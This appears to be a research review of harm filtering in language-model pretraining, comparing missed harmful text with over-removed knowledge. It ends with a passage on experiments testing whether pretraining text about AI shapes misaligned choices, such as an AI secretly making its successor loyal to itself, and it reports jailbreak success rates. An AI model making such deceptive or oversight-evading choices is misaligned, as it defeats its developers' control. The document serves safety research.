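# Can post-training repair a harm filter's mistakes? Missed harmful documents compared with over-removed knowledge

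## The two mistakes of a harm filter and what repairing them means

Harm filtering removes dangerous or abusive text from the data developers use to train a language model. The datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers filter them with software, which makes two kinds of mistakes. It misses some harmful documents, and it removes some harmless or useful ones, which is called over-removal. Training continues after the stage at which developers usually filter, so they may be able to repair either mistake later.

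### How developers build a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Developers measure the error as a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. A low loss on medical articles is therefore a rough sign that the model has learned some medicine.

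Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this procedure to a vast amount of mostly web text. Midtraining then repeats it in a shorter run, with a larger share of high-quality or specialized text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining, which they call annealing. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters, and they filtered out text about biological weapons. These two stages produce a base model, which can continue almost any text, including an insult or a laboratory protocol, but has no settled habit of answering questions.

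Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example conversations, with the same loss as before, so that it learns to answer in the same manner. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

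Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as only bringing them out in a form that people can use. If so, post-training should be good at steering a model's existing capabilities but poor at adding new ones.

### How a filter makes its mistakes

A word list is the filter that takes the least compute. EleutherAI, the research group behind the 6.9-billion-parameter models, describes one in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, with about 6,000 terms that are relatively specific to discussions of biological risk. Around 90 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. The rest can be removed immediately or sent to a classifier, a small model that judges the text as a whole. In their strongest filter, O'Brien and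 colleagues removed them immediately, which cut 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

A classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used this method in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* to remove documents with content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As an invented example, suppose a collection holds one million documents, 10,000 of them harmful, and scores run from 0 to 1.

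| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 100 | 90,000 |

Lowering the threshold can only add to the documents removed, so misses can only fall and over-removal can only rise. The tradeoff also gets worse as the threshold drops. Moving from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 900 more harmful documents but removes 80,000 more harmless ones, about 89 for each harmful document caught. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1 in this collection, so even at the threshold in the middle row, where the classifier removes only about 1 percent of harmless documents, it removes more harmless documents than harmful ones.

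Only a better classifier can reduce both mistakes at once, and it is hard to know which classifier is better, because nobody has the correct label for every web page. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents generated with a language model. A large model prompted with a written definition of the forbidden content did best. When they added it as a second check to their filter, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons-related questions, the opposite of what they wanted. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones, and they dropped the second check.

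Filtering whole documents is also imprecise. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from stray French phrases in those pages. A document filter can only keep or remove such a page as a whole. They tested removing single tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When both methods reduced the model's medical knowledge equally, removing tokens did less damage to its knowledge of biology than removing documents.

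### The claim in its two halves

One argument for filtering lightly is that post-training can suppress behavior a model learned from harmful documents the filter missed, but cannot restore knowledge the model lacks because the filter removed too much. Someone who accepts both claims will prefer misses, because post-training can still repair them.

A search found no author who states both halves of the claim, the one about missed harmful documents and the one about over-removed knowledge, and the claim appears to combine separate findings. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI systems shapes the behavior of models trained on it, comes closest. It compared models trained with and without such text, and the difference between them largely disappeared after post-training. This covers the half about suppressing the effects of missed harmful documents, but only for one kind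 of text. The study also lists the risk of removing useful data among its reasons not to filter, which hints at the other half.

Support for the claim about restoration comes from research with a different purpose. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could teach a filtered model what the filter had kept from it. Their models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to weapons, which they count as a success. For a developer who had removed too much biology by accident, the same result would be a discouraging estimate of how much training the repair would take.

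OpenAI argued the reverse in 2022. For its image generator, DALL·E 2, the company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data and set the threshold to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false alarms. OpenAI reasoned in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that developers can always fine-tune a model with more data later, whereas "it's much harder to make the model forget something that it has already learned." Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, likewise hold that unsafe patterns learned in pretraining are hard to remove. Rathi and Radford go further. They call it extremely hard to remove a capability from a base model, and they expect that a developer could train filtered dual-use text (text with both peaceful and dangerous uses) back in with reasonable efficiency.

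Part of this disagreement is about the words "suppress" and "remove". A model that declines to recite a recipe may still store it, so suppressing knowledge doesn't necessarily remove it. OpenAI's remark about forgetting therefore doesn't contradict the claim about suppression, as long as suppression isn't taken to mean removal.

The claim that post-training cannot restore removed knowledge has a similar weakness, because it often can with enough additional training, and estimates of how much is needed differ widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model of about one billion parameters on data from which they had filtered medicine. The model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical articles, roughly one part in 200,000 of the text it had seen in pretraining, to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. That is far less than the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment,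 but the two experiments measured different things. Loss on medical articles measures how well a model predicts medical prose, while the biology experiment scored answers to factual questions, and a model may learn a field's vocabulary and style well before its facts. The smaller number therefore probably understates what a full repair would take.

### Dispositions, knowledge and four cases

The effect of a filter mistake on a model depends on whether the document would teach a disposition or knowledge. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests, and it doesn't require precise facts. Knowledge means specific facts or technical content that the model can recall without being shown them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects the two differently. Either kind of mistake can involve a disposition or knowledge,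 so there are four cases to distinguish.

When a harm filter misses a toxic rant, such as a long forum post abusing some group, the model learns hardly any facts from it but becomes slightly more likely to write similar abuse. Repairing this mistake means getting the model to stop writing such text.

A hazardous manual that the filter misses may contain the steps for making something dangerous. Post-training can teach the model to refuse requests for those steps, but the refusal does not remove them from the model, so someone who gets around it can still obtain them.

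Over-removal can affect a model's dispositions more than its knowledge. For example, a word list may throw out a page of advice for victims of domestic violence because it contains many violent words. The model loses few facts, but it does lose an example of people talking about abuse with care, and losing enough such pages may shift its habits. OpenAI measured a similar effect in an image generator. Its filter cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 percent and that of "man" by only 6 percent, and the filtered model produced almost exclusively men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on the same filtered data, giving more weight to the kinds of image the filter had thinned out, and the results moved much closer to those of the unfiltered model. Later training therefore repaired this case of over-removal without restoring any removed images, but it only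 had to correct a skewed default, not replace missing facts.

The restoration half of the question concerns removed biology text. When a filter removes a virology lecture because it resembles a weapons document, the lecture's facts are lost too unless other pages repeat them. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter does the most damage to chemistry and biology. Reweighting the remaining data, as OpenAI did, would not help much here because the missing facts have to be supplied.

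Real documents do not always fit a single category. A rant can contain a home address, and a manual's tone can encourage the reader.

### Four tests of a repair

A repair can look complete in one experiment and absent in another, depending on how the experimenters measured it. Four tests reveal most of the difference.

The mildest test uses plain questions from a user who is not trying to trick the model. After a repaired miss, the model should not insult anyone or hand over the manual, and after repaired over-removal, it should answer the virology question correctly. Even this test can mislead. On a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant biology, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. They removed every question that three other models could answer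 from the options alone, which left 868.

Unusual or hostile prompts are a harder test of the model. An attacker may wrap the request in a story, or put a series of answered questions before it so that the model continues the pattern. The attack success rate is the share of such attempts that produce the harmful output. Restored knowledge needs harder tests too, of a different kind. A model that learned a fact late and in one wording should still produce it when the question is asked differently or without a list of options.

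The third test is further fine-tuning, which can be adversarial, with data meant to bring the suppressed material back, or benign, with harmless data and no bad intent. O'Brien and colleagues show that even benign fine-tuning can undo a repair. They compared their filtered models with a model trained on unfiltered data, in effect one whose filter had missed everything. They treated this model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. On direct questions about weapons-related biology, the treated model showed about as little knowledge as the filtered ones. When they then fine-tuned both on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge than before. One proposed explanation for such fragility, known as shallow alignment, is that safety training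 mainly changes the first few words of a response. For restored knowledge, the test is whether the new facts survive the next round of training.

The remaining test of a repair is how much it damages the model's other abilities and how much data it needs. Teaching the model to refuse every question about viruses suppresses the harmful manual the filter missed, but it also creates a new kind of over-removal. A repair that needs hundreds of millions of tokens of expert text may be possible in principle but impractical for a small team. Experimenters usually check for side effects with general benchmarks on subjects far from the filtered topic, and with tests on closely related subjects such as school biology, where damage tends to show up earlier.

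### Why the claim bears on the threshold

The developer has to choose the threshold before pretraining starts, and retraining from scratch to correct it is expensive. If both halves of the claim hold, the developer should set the threshold high and leave the misses to post-training. If OpenAI's reasoning from 2022 is right, it should set the threshold low. OpenAI's filter removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke none of its rules. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little.

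The answer may depend on the type of harmful text. If post-training works well on insults but not on weapons knowledge, a developer could filter insults leniently and weapons knowledge strictly. It also matters whether the developer publishes the model's parameters. A company that keeps them on its own servers controls all further fine-tuning and has to worry mostly about prompts. Once it publishes them, anyone can fine-tune the model, so a repair that does not survive fine-tuning protects very little.

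## Experiments that leave harmful text in pretraining or take it out

The most direct way to test whether post-training can make up for a lenient filter is to pretrain the same model several times, changing only the amount of harmful text in the data, and then give every copy the same post-training. Pretraining is expensive, so these experiments have used small models, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Nearly all of them study toxicity (insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups) or a general willingness to help with harmful requests. Both are dispositions rather than knowledge, so the results apply far more to toxic rants that a filter misses than to hazardous manuals.

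### Marking harmful text early or late

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared teaching a model human preferences throughout pretraining with adding them at the end. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, and a classifier scored every sentence of the data for toxicity. The best method, conditional training, keeps all the text and puts a marker before each sentence to show whether it is acceptable, so the model learns to associate each marker with a kind of text. To get clean output, the user prompts the model with the marker for acceptable text. By the classifier's estimate, the average probability that a model's output was toxic was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training.

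Korbak and colleagues tested late repair by taking ordinary models that had seen 50 or 90 percent of the data and training them on the rest with markers. Neither caught up with the model that had seen markers from the start. In a similar experiment on leaks of personal information, such as names and email addresses, the score (detected items per character of text) was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Even a tenth of the data is much more than the 0.1 to 1.6 percent used in the fine-tuning runs that Korbak and colleagues cite for comparison. The late-trained model was also easier to attack. An automated search for prompts that draw out personal information took ten rounds to raise the early-trained model's score to the level the late-trained model reached after one.

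These results are evidence against late repair, but only weak evidence against repair through post-training as developers practice it now. The models were too small to be useful assistants, and the late stage was supervised fine-tuning. The team also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did worse.

In the same comparison, filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text, but in the experiments on personal information and Python coding style it also reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did.

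A toxicity filter can also make a model worse at recognizing abuse, because it removes examples the model could learn from. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. They scored documents with the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed those above a threshold, which they set at five different levels. Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. The models that identified toxic text best were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the least toxic documents.

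### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, extended this comparison to the later stages of training. Earlier work had found that methods such as DPO only bypass the parts of a model that produce toxic text, leaving them in place. Li, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if post-training can't remove toxicity, the model might as well learn the concept well enough to be steered away from it.

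Researchers pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on C4, a collection of web pages that excludes pages containing words from a list of obscenities. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of C4 text the same, so a lack of clean text could not explain any difference between the models. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each mixture from different random starting points.

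The researchers then gave each model 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a collection of statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective API rated the toxicity of what the models wrote from 0 to 100. Before some of these tests, the researchers applied treatments that included a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and steering. For steering, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activations away from the toxic side as the model wrote. Li and colleagues count all of these treatments as post-training, although the instruction and steering don't change the model's parameters.

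| Treatment | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

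Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic on both collections than the model trained only on C4. After DPO it was much less toxic than the C4 model, which DPO hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score by about 12 points and the C4 model's by only 2, leaving the two nearly level at 37.6 and 39.3. It therefore removed the 4chan model's initial disadvantage but gave it little advantage over the C4 model.

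The two models that had gone through DPO predicted ordinary web text about equally well (losses of 2.73 and 2.71). Steering at full strength, however, raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so its low score of 2.6 came from a model that had become noticeably worse at writing. The 4chan model still scored better than the C4 model at similar losses. With medium steering it scored 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the C4 model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, at a loss of 2.88.

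The 4chan text did little harm to general ability. Li and colleagues compared models trained on the same total number of tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 school and university subjects, was 31.2 percent with no 4chan text, 32.8 percent when 4chan made up 20 percent of the training data, and 31.4 percent when it made up 25 percent.

The benefit peaks when toxic text makes up about 10 to 15 percent of the pretraining data. On Toxigen, the toxicity scores after DPO were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 for shares of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. On RealToxicityPrompts, the score was lowest at 10 percent and rose again at 15. With steering, toxicity also rose again beyond 10 percent. Li and colleagues do not fully explain the turning point and advise developers to find it by trial. A likely reason is that adding toxic text keeps making the untreated model more toxic, while its ability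 to recognize toxicity improves less and less. In every treated case the paper reports, a model with a 20 percent share was still less toxic than one with none.

These experiments support the claim that post-training can suppress what a model learned from toxic text, at least on ordinary prompts. There is less evidence from harder tests. Li and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that uses access to a model's parameters to find a string that makes it comply, on 200 harmful requests per model. Without steering, the attack worked on 80 percent of requests to the C4 model and 82 percent to the 4chan model. With strong steering, it worked on 46 and 38.5 percent, but with so few requests, the difference between the two models could easily be chance. The researchers did not attack the models that had gone through DPO and report no further fine-tuning of any treated model, so it is unknown whether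 the better suppression would last.

### Why recognizing abuse might help

The proposed mechanism concerns how a network stores concepts. Researchers often describe a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of the network's activations. A network has to represent many more features than this space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which is known as superposition. Pushing the activations along one feature's direction therefore also shifts any features that overlap with it.

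Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length one. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. It also gives the size of the side effect. If entanglement is 0.8, then pushing the activations one unit along a feature's direction shifts them 0.8 units along the direction of its nearest neighbor.

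With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can't fall below √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). For three features in a plane, this minimum is √(1/4), or 0.5, which they reach when their directions are 120 degrees apart. A network can lower one feature's entanglement below that only by raising it for others. If two of the three directions lie 20 degrees apart and the third is nearly perpendicular to both, the third has an entanglement of about 0.17, but the other two rise to 0.94. A model that has seen a lot of abuse might give toxicity a more separate direction, like the third one here, which it could then suppress with less damage to everything else.

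To test whether more data reduces entanglement, the researchers trained a small network on sequences of symbols generated by three simple rules. Each rule produced four distinct sequences, giving twelve features that the network had to represent in only four dimensions. If the features were spread evenly, each would have an entanglement of at least 0.43. Features the network saw often in training settled at around 0.8. When one rule supplied less training data than the other two, its features were more entangled than theirs, and the gap shrank as the researchers increased that rule's share of the data. They repeated the experiment with ten random starting points.

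The evidence from the actual language models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell toxic from harmless statements. They did this at each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the text. Probes on the model with 25 percent 4chan text were more accurate on average than those on the C4 model, by about one percentage point (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more than the average because steering acts on the 30 best heads.

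A probe measures how well a direction separates toxic from harmless text, which is related to, but not the same as, how much that direction overlaps with unrelated features. Li and colleagues measured that overlap, called entanglement, only in the miniature network. The entanglement explanation also fits steering better than DPO, because DPO doesn't push along a chosen direction. DPO may have worked better on the 4chan model simply because there is more to correct in a model that often produces abuse. The researchers did not try to tell these explanations apart.

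### Training on safe text alone

Maini and colleagues scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and compared a model pretrained on unfiltered pages with one pretrained only on pages scoring 0. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the training data contained 600 billion tokens. All the models received the same post-training, about a tenth of which consisted of refusals of harmful requests.

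The base model trained on unfiltered pages completed 44 percent of harmful prompts. After post-training it complied with almost none, so by the least demanding test, post-training had repaired it. But after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of harmless grade-school math problems, its attack success rate rose to 38.8 percent. The model trained only on safe pages did worse, at 43.8 percent.

Maini and colleagues explain this by saying that a model trained without unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, but the gap is only five points, and no other comparison in the experiment isolates the effect of leaving harmful pages in. Adding new text about harm produced much larger gains. The team had a language model rewrite the mildly unsafe pages with an explanation of what was wrong. In one example, an archive entry for a postcard of a 1920 lynching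 in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding these pages lowered the attack success rate after the math fine-tuning to 33.6 percent. Turning the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request lowered it to 25.1 percent, and turning those dialogues into short articles on ethics lowered it to 20.0 percent.

The final ingredient resembles conditional training. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random places in unsafe pages, so the model learned to expect the tag near harmful text. During generation, a search procedure drafts several continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. With all the ingredients combined, the attack success rate after the math fine-tuning was 8.4 percent. It was about 30 percent when the team introduced the tag only during fine-tuning. As in Korbak and colleagues'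 experiments, introducing the markers late worked less well, this time in a model almost 14 times the size of theirs.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), whose team shares several members with Maini's, varied when safety material was introduced. They kept the same model size, the same 600 billion tokens and the same kinds of rewritten text, refusals and tags. Three models trained on only safe pages for the first 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens, then switched to the mixture with the safety material. A fourth, labeled 100 percent, trained on only safe pages throughout.

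With ordinary text generation, the base models that switched at 20 or 60 percent of the tokens were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. The ranking was similar after post-training. After further fine-tuning on math, switching at 20 percent worked best, and switching from the start worked nearly as well. The search procedure that avoids the tag worked best with models that had seen the tag from the first token. Sam and colleagues suggest that the link between the tag and harmful text gets stronger the longer the tag is in training. Against the GCG attack, however, the models that switched at 20 or 60 percent were much more resistant than the other two when the search procedure was in use.

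Sam and colleagues compared their safe-only model with models given added safety material, not with one trained on unfiltered text. Its poor showing therefore doesn't confirm the earlier result, and the evidence for the five-point gap between unfiltered and safe-only data still comes from the experiment by Maini and colleagues. The effect of timing is also hard to separate from that of quantity, because a model that switches earlier trains on more safety material. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, though, since Sam and colleagues point out that more safety material didn't always make a model safer.

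Their design also tests over-removal. The model that switched at 60 percent of pretraining read only safe pages for 360 billion tokens, then trained on 240 billion more that included the sensitive subjects in rewritten form. In ordinary generation it was safer than the model trained only on safe pages, both before and after post-training, so the damage that strict filtering did to its behavior was reversible late in pretraining. The late switch may not have restored factual knowledge, though. On TriviaQA, a quiz of factual questions, the model that had the rewritten text from the start answered 12.7 percent correctly, the one that switched at 20 percent answered 10.0 percent, the one that switched at 60 percent answered 5.8 percent, and the safe-only model answered 6.0 percent.

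The trivia results from Sam and colleagues need caution, because an earlier experiment by Maini and colleagues found little difference. Their safe-only model scored 34.6 percent on TriviaQA and the unfiltered one 35.2 percent, and adding the rewritten pages lowered the score slightly. The two models' averages over nine standard benchmarks were nearly identical, at 42.7 and 42.8 percent. Sam and colleagues asked the questions without giving any worked examples first, which usually makes scores low and unstable for models of this size, so the differences they found may be partly due to the test format.

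### What toxicity filters remove by mistake

Question answering gives the clearest sign that toxicity filters remove useful text. Longpre and colleagues tested their models on dozens of question sets from different fields and compared the scores with those of a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Toxicity threshold | Share of C4 removed | Average change in question answering | Biomedical questions |
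|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5% | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| 0.7 | 14% | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | 24% | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| 0.3 | 39% | −2.7 | −2.5 |

Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have performed worse simply because they had less training data. Results from their quality filter make that unlikely to be the full explanation. Removing the 9 percent of documents that a classifier rated lowest in quality improved question answering by 2.5 points on average, and performance was still slightly above the baseline after more than half of the data was removed. The documents a toxicity filter removes must therefore be more useful than average low-quality text. One reason is that toxicity and quality often go together. Among the sources they examined, books contained the most profane and sexual text and also ranked near the top for quality, so a toxicity filter removes many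 novels. The biomedical losses could have a similar cause, since medical writing often mentions sex and bodily harm, but Longpre and colleagues did not test this.

Simple mistakes by the classifier add to the problem. Maini and colleagues list errors by the smaller models they tried as scorers. One gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 out of 5 for "illegal activity", and another gave an article about homemade robotic sunglasses a 4 for possible self-harm and radiation exposure. The researchers chose a more reliable model for the actual filtering, but combined it with a second classifier and always used the higher of the two scores, accepting more false alarms to catch as much unsafe text as possible.

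Filters can also remove mentions of some groups of people more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over five samples of recent web pages, each with around 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in a database. They sorted the people into Western men and women and "post-colonial" men and women, a group that includes minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men, compared with 3.0 percent for post-colonial women and 1.6 percent for post-colonial men. One classifier removed 0.89 percent of mentions of Western women, about four times the rate for Western men, while the Perspective API removed between 0.11 and 0.13 percent for all four groups.

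Not all of this is over-removal. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, and a developer who wants pornography out of the data will accept that loss. The overall shift is also small compared with the existing imbalance. Women accounted for about 21.5 percent of the mentions in the unfiltered samples and would account for about 21.2 percent after the harshest word list. Averages can hide more specific losses, though, such as pages of sexual health advice, and counting named people is a poor way to estimate how many of those pages are gone.

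Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no model, so we can't tell from their counts whether such losses change a model's behavior or whether post-training would undo the change. OpenAI's reweighting largely undid a similar change, but in an image generator. Longpre and colleagues came closest to testing a repair for text, because they fine-tuned each model on the task before testing it. For question answering, this training mostly teaches the format, so it wasn't a real attempt to replace what the filter removed. For toxicity detection, it was a direct attempt at repair, since every model was trained on labeled examples like those in the test, but the models pretrained on heavily filtered data still did worse.

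Another experiment in the same study shows the size of such a gap more clearly. The researchers left out one source of data instead of filtering. The source was a web collection that made up 6.9 percent of the total and was among the most toxic. After fine-tuning, scores on four toxicity detection tests were 0.5 to 2.3 points lower than with the full data. Two points might matter to a developer who needs a content moderator, but most of the model's ability to detect toxicity clearly came from fine-tuning.

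Results were similar for the age of the data. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, and fine-tuned them on examples from particular years. Performance fell by 2.8 points on average for each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test, and by 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test. Up-to-date fine-tuning examples recovered most of the potential loss, but a small deficit from pretraining remained. The researchers say fine-tuning does not overcome this deficit, which is true of the amount they used, but they did not test whether much more would close the gap.

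### From large doses to a filter's misses

Whether the 4chan experiment supports lenient filtering depends on how much abuse gets through. The mixtures that made the model respond better to DPO contained 5 to 20 percent 4chan text. In the invented collection from the threshold example, harmful documents make up about 0.1 percent of what the middle threshold lets through and only 0.4 percent of what the most lenient one does.

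Unfiltered web text may come closer to the helpful range, depending on how one measures toxicity. In the unfiltered version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, about 5 percent of documents scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier scored single sentences that mention people, and every classifier flagged less than 1 percent of them. A developer who doesn't filter for toxicity might therefore get some of the benefit that Li and colleagues describe, but one whose filter misses a little toxic text probably won't.

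None of these experiments varied the amount of harmful text that a filter misses, so the effect of a small residue has to be inferred. It may teach a model the harmful behavior without teaching the model to recognize it, which would make misses harder to repair than the 4chan results suggest. The closest test is the model that Li and colleagues trained on C4 alone. The word list had removed the most obvious obscenities from its data, but some abusive text must have remained. This model scored 41.4 on Toxigen, and DPO lowered that only to 38.9. Part of the score may come from the prompts, since a model can continue a hateful statement in the same style without having read much abuse. Even so, in this experiment DPO improved the model with the cleanest data the least.

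The missed documents also differ in kind from 4chan posts. A filter is best at catching blatant abuse, so what it misses will be milder, more cleverly worded or of a type it wasn't built to find. This last group can be large. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the words the C4 list matched most often were about pornography, while those matched most often by a list drawn from a hate speech database were about race and, less often, women. A developer who relies on the C4 list will leave most racist text in place. Classifiers also disagree with each other. One flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that another flagged as hateful. Abusive text that a filter misses may be poor material for teaching a model to recognize abuse.

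The inference could fail if the amount of toxic text matters rather than its share. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the share and amount of toxic text rose together in their experiment, and a 5 percent share came to roughly one billion tokens. In a pretraining run of ten trillion tokens, toxic text left at a 0.1 percent share would come to ten billion tokens. If a model needs a certain number of examples to form a clear concept of toxicity, even a well-filtered large dataset might contain enough of them. The results from their miniature network don't settle this either, because share and amount also changed together there.

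However, a developer can teach a model to recognize harm without relying on documents the filter missed. Maini and colleagues added rewritten pages, refusals and tags that taught their models about harm together with a judgment of it. After the math fine-tuning, those models kept refusing far more often than the model trained only on unfiltered pages.

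## Experiments with pretraining text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains stories, essays and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Most of this text is not toxic, so a toxicity filter would let it through. It could still teach a bad disposition, because post-training teaches the model to act as an AI assistant, and the model may then act the way its training text describes AI systems acting. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against its developers' intentions, for example by lying to them or avoiding shutdown.

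*Alignment Pretraining*, by a team at Geodesic Research, is the first controlled test of this idea. Its models have 6.9 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest models in the toxicity experiments.

### Four versions of one model

The Geodesic team pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied the text about AI. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team used a list of terms to remove text about AI. The remaining two used the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens in both stages. In one set of documents, AI systems gave in to a temptation, and in the other they resisted it. Language models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

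The team tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values while appearing to comply. The team told each model that it was an AI and counted how often it picked the misaligned action. Small models often favor whichever option comes first, so the team averaged the results over four wordings of the prompt, each with the options in both orders.

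The researchers took 2,671 of these scenarios from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents depict AI systems in similar situations. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

On the article questions, the base models chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time with unfiltered data, 31 percent with AI text removed, 51 percent with added misaligned text and 9 percent with added aligned text. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40, 22, 40 and 6 percent. Ordinary web text about AI therefore made the model somewhat more likely to choose the misaligned action, and adding aligned text helped far more than removing all text about AI. Adding misaligned text raised the rate slightly on the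 article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so 51 percent doesn't show a preference for misbehavior.

### The same models after post-training

All the models then received the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The team describes 150,000 of the conversations (7 percent) as safety examples, but its breakdown by dataset adds up to about 110,000 (5 percent). About 27,000 of the DPO pairs (10 percent) also concerned safety.

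The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. After post-training, the team put a system prompt before each question telling the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The table also includes models that received synthetic documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in a short run of continued pretraining afterwards (one billion tokens, half of them synthetic).

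| Text about AI in the training data | Base, articles | Base, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned text throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned text in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned text after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
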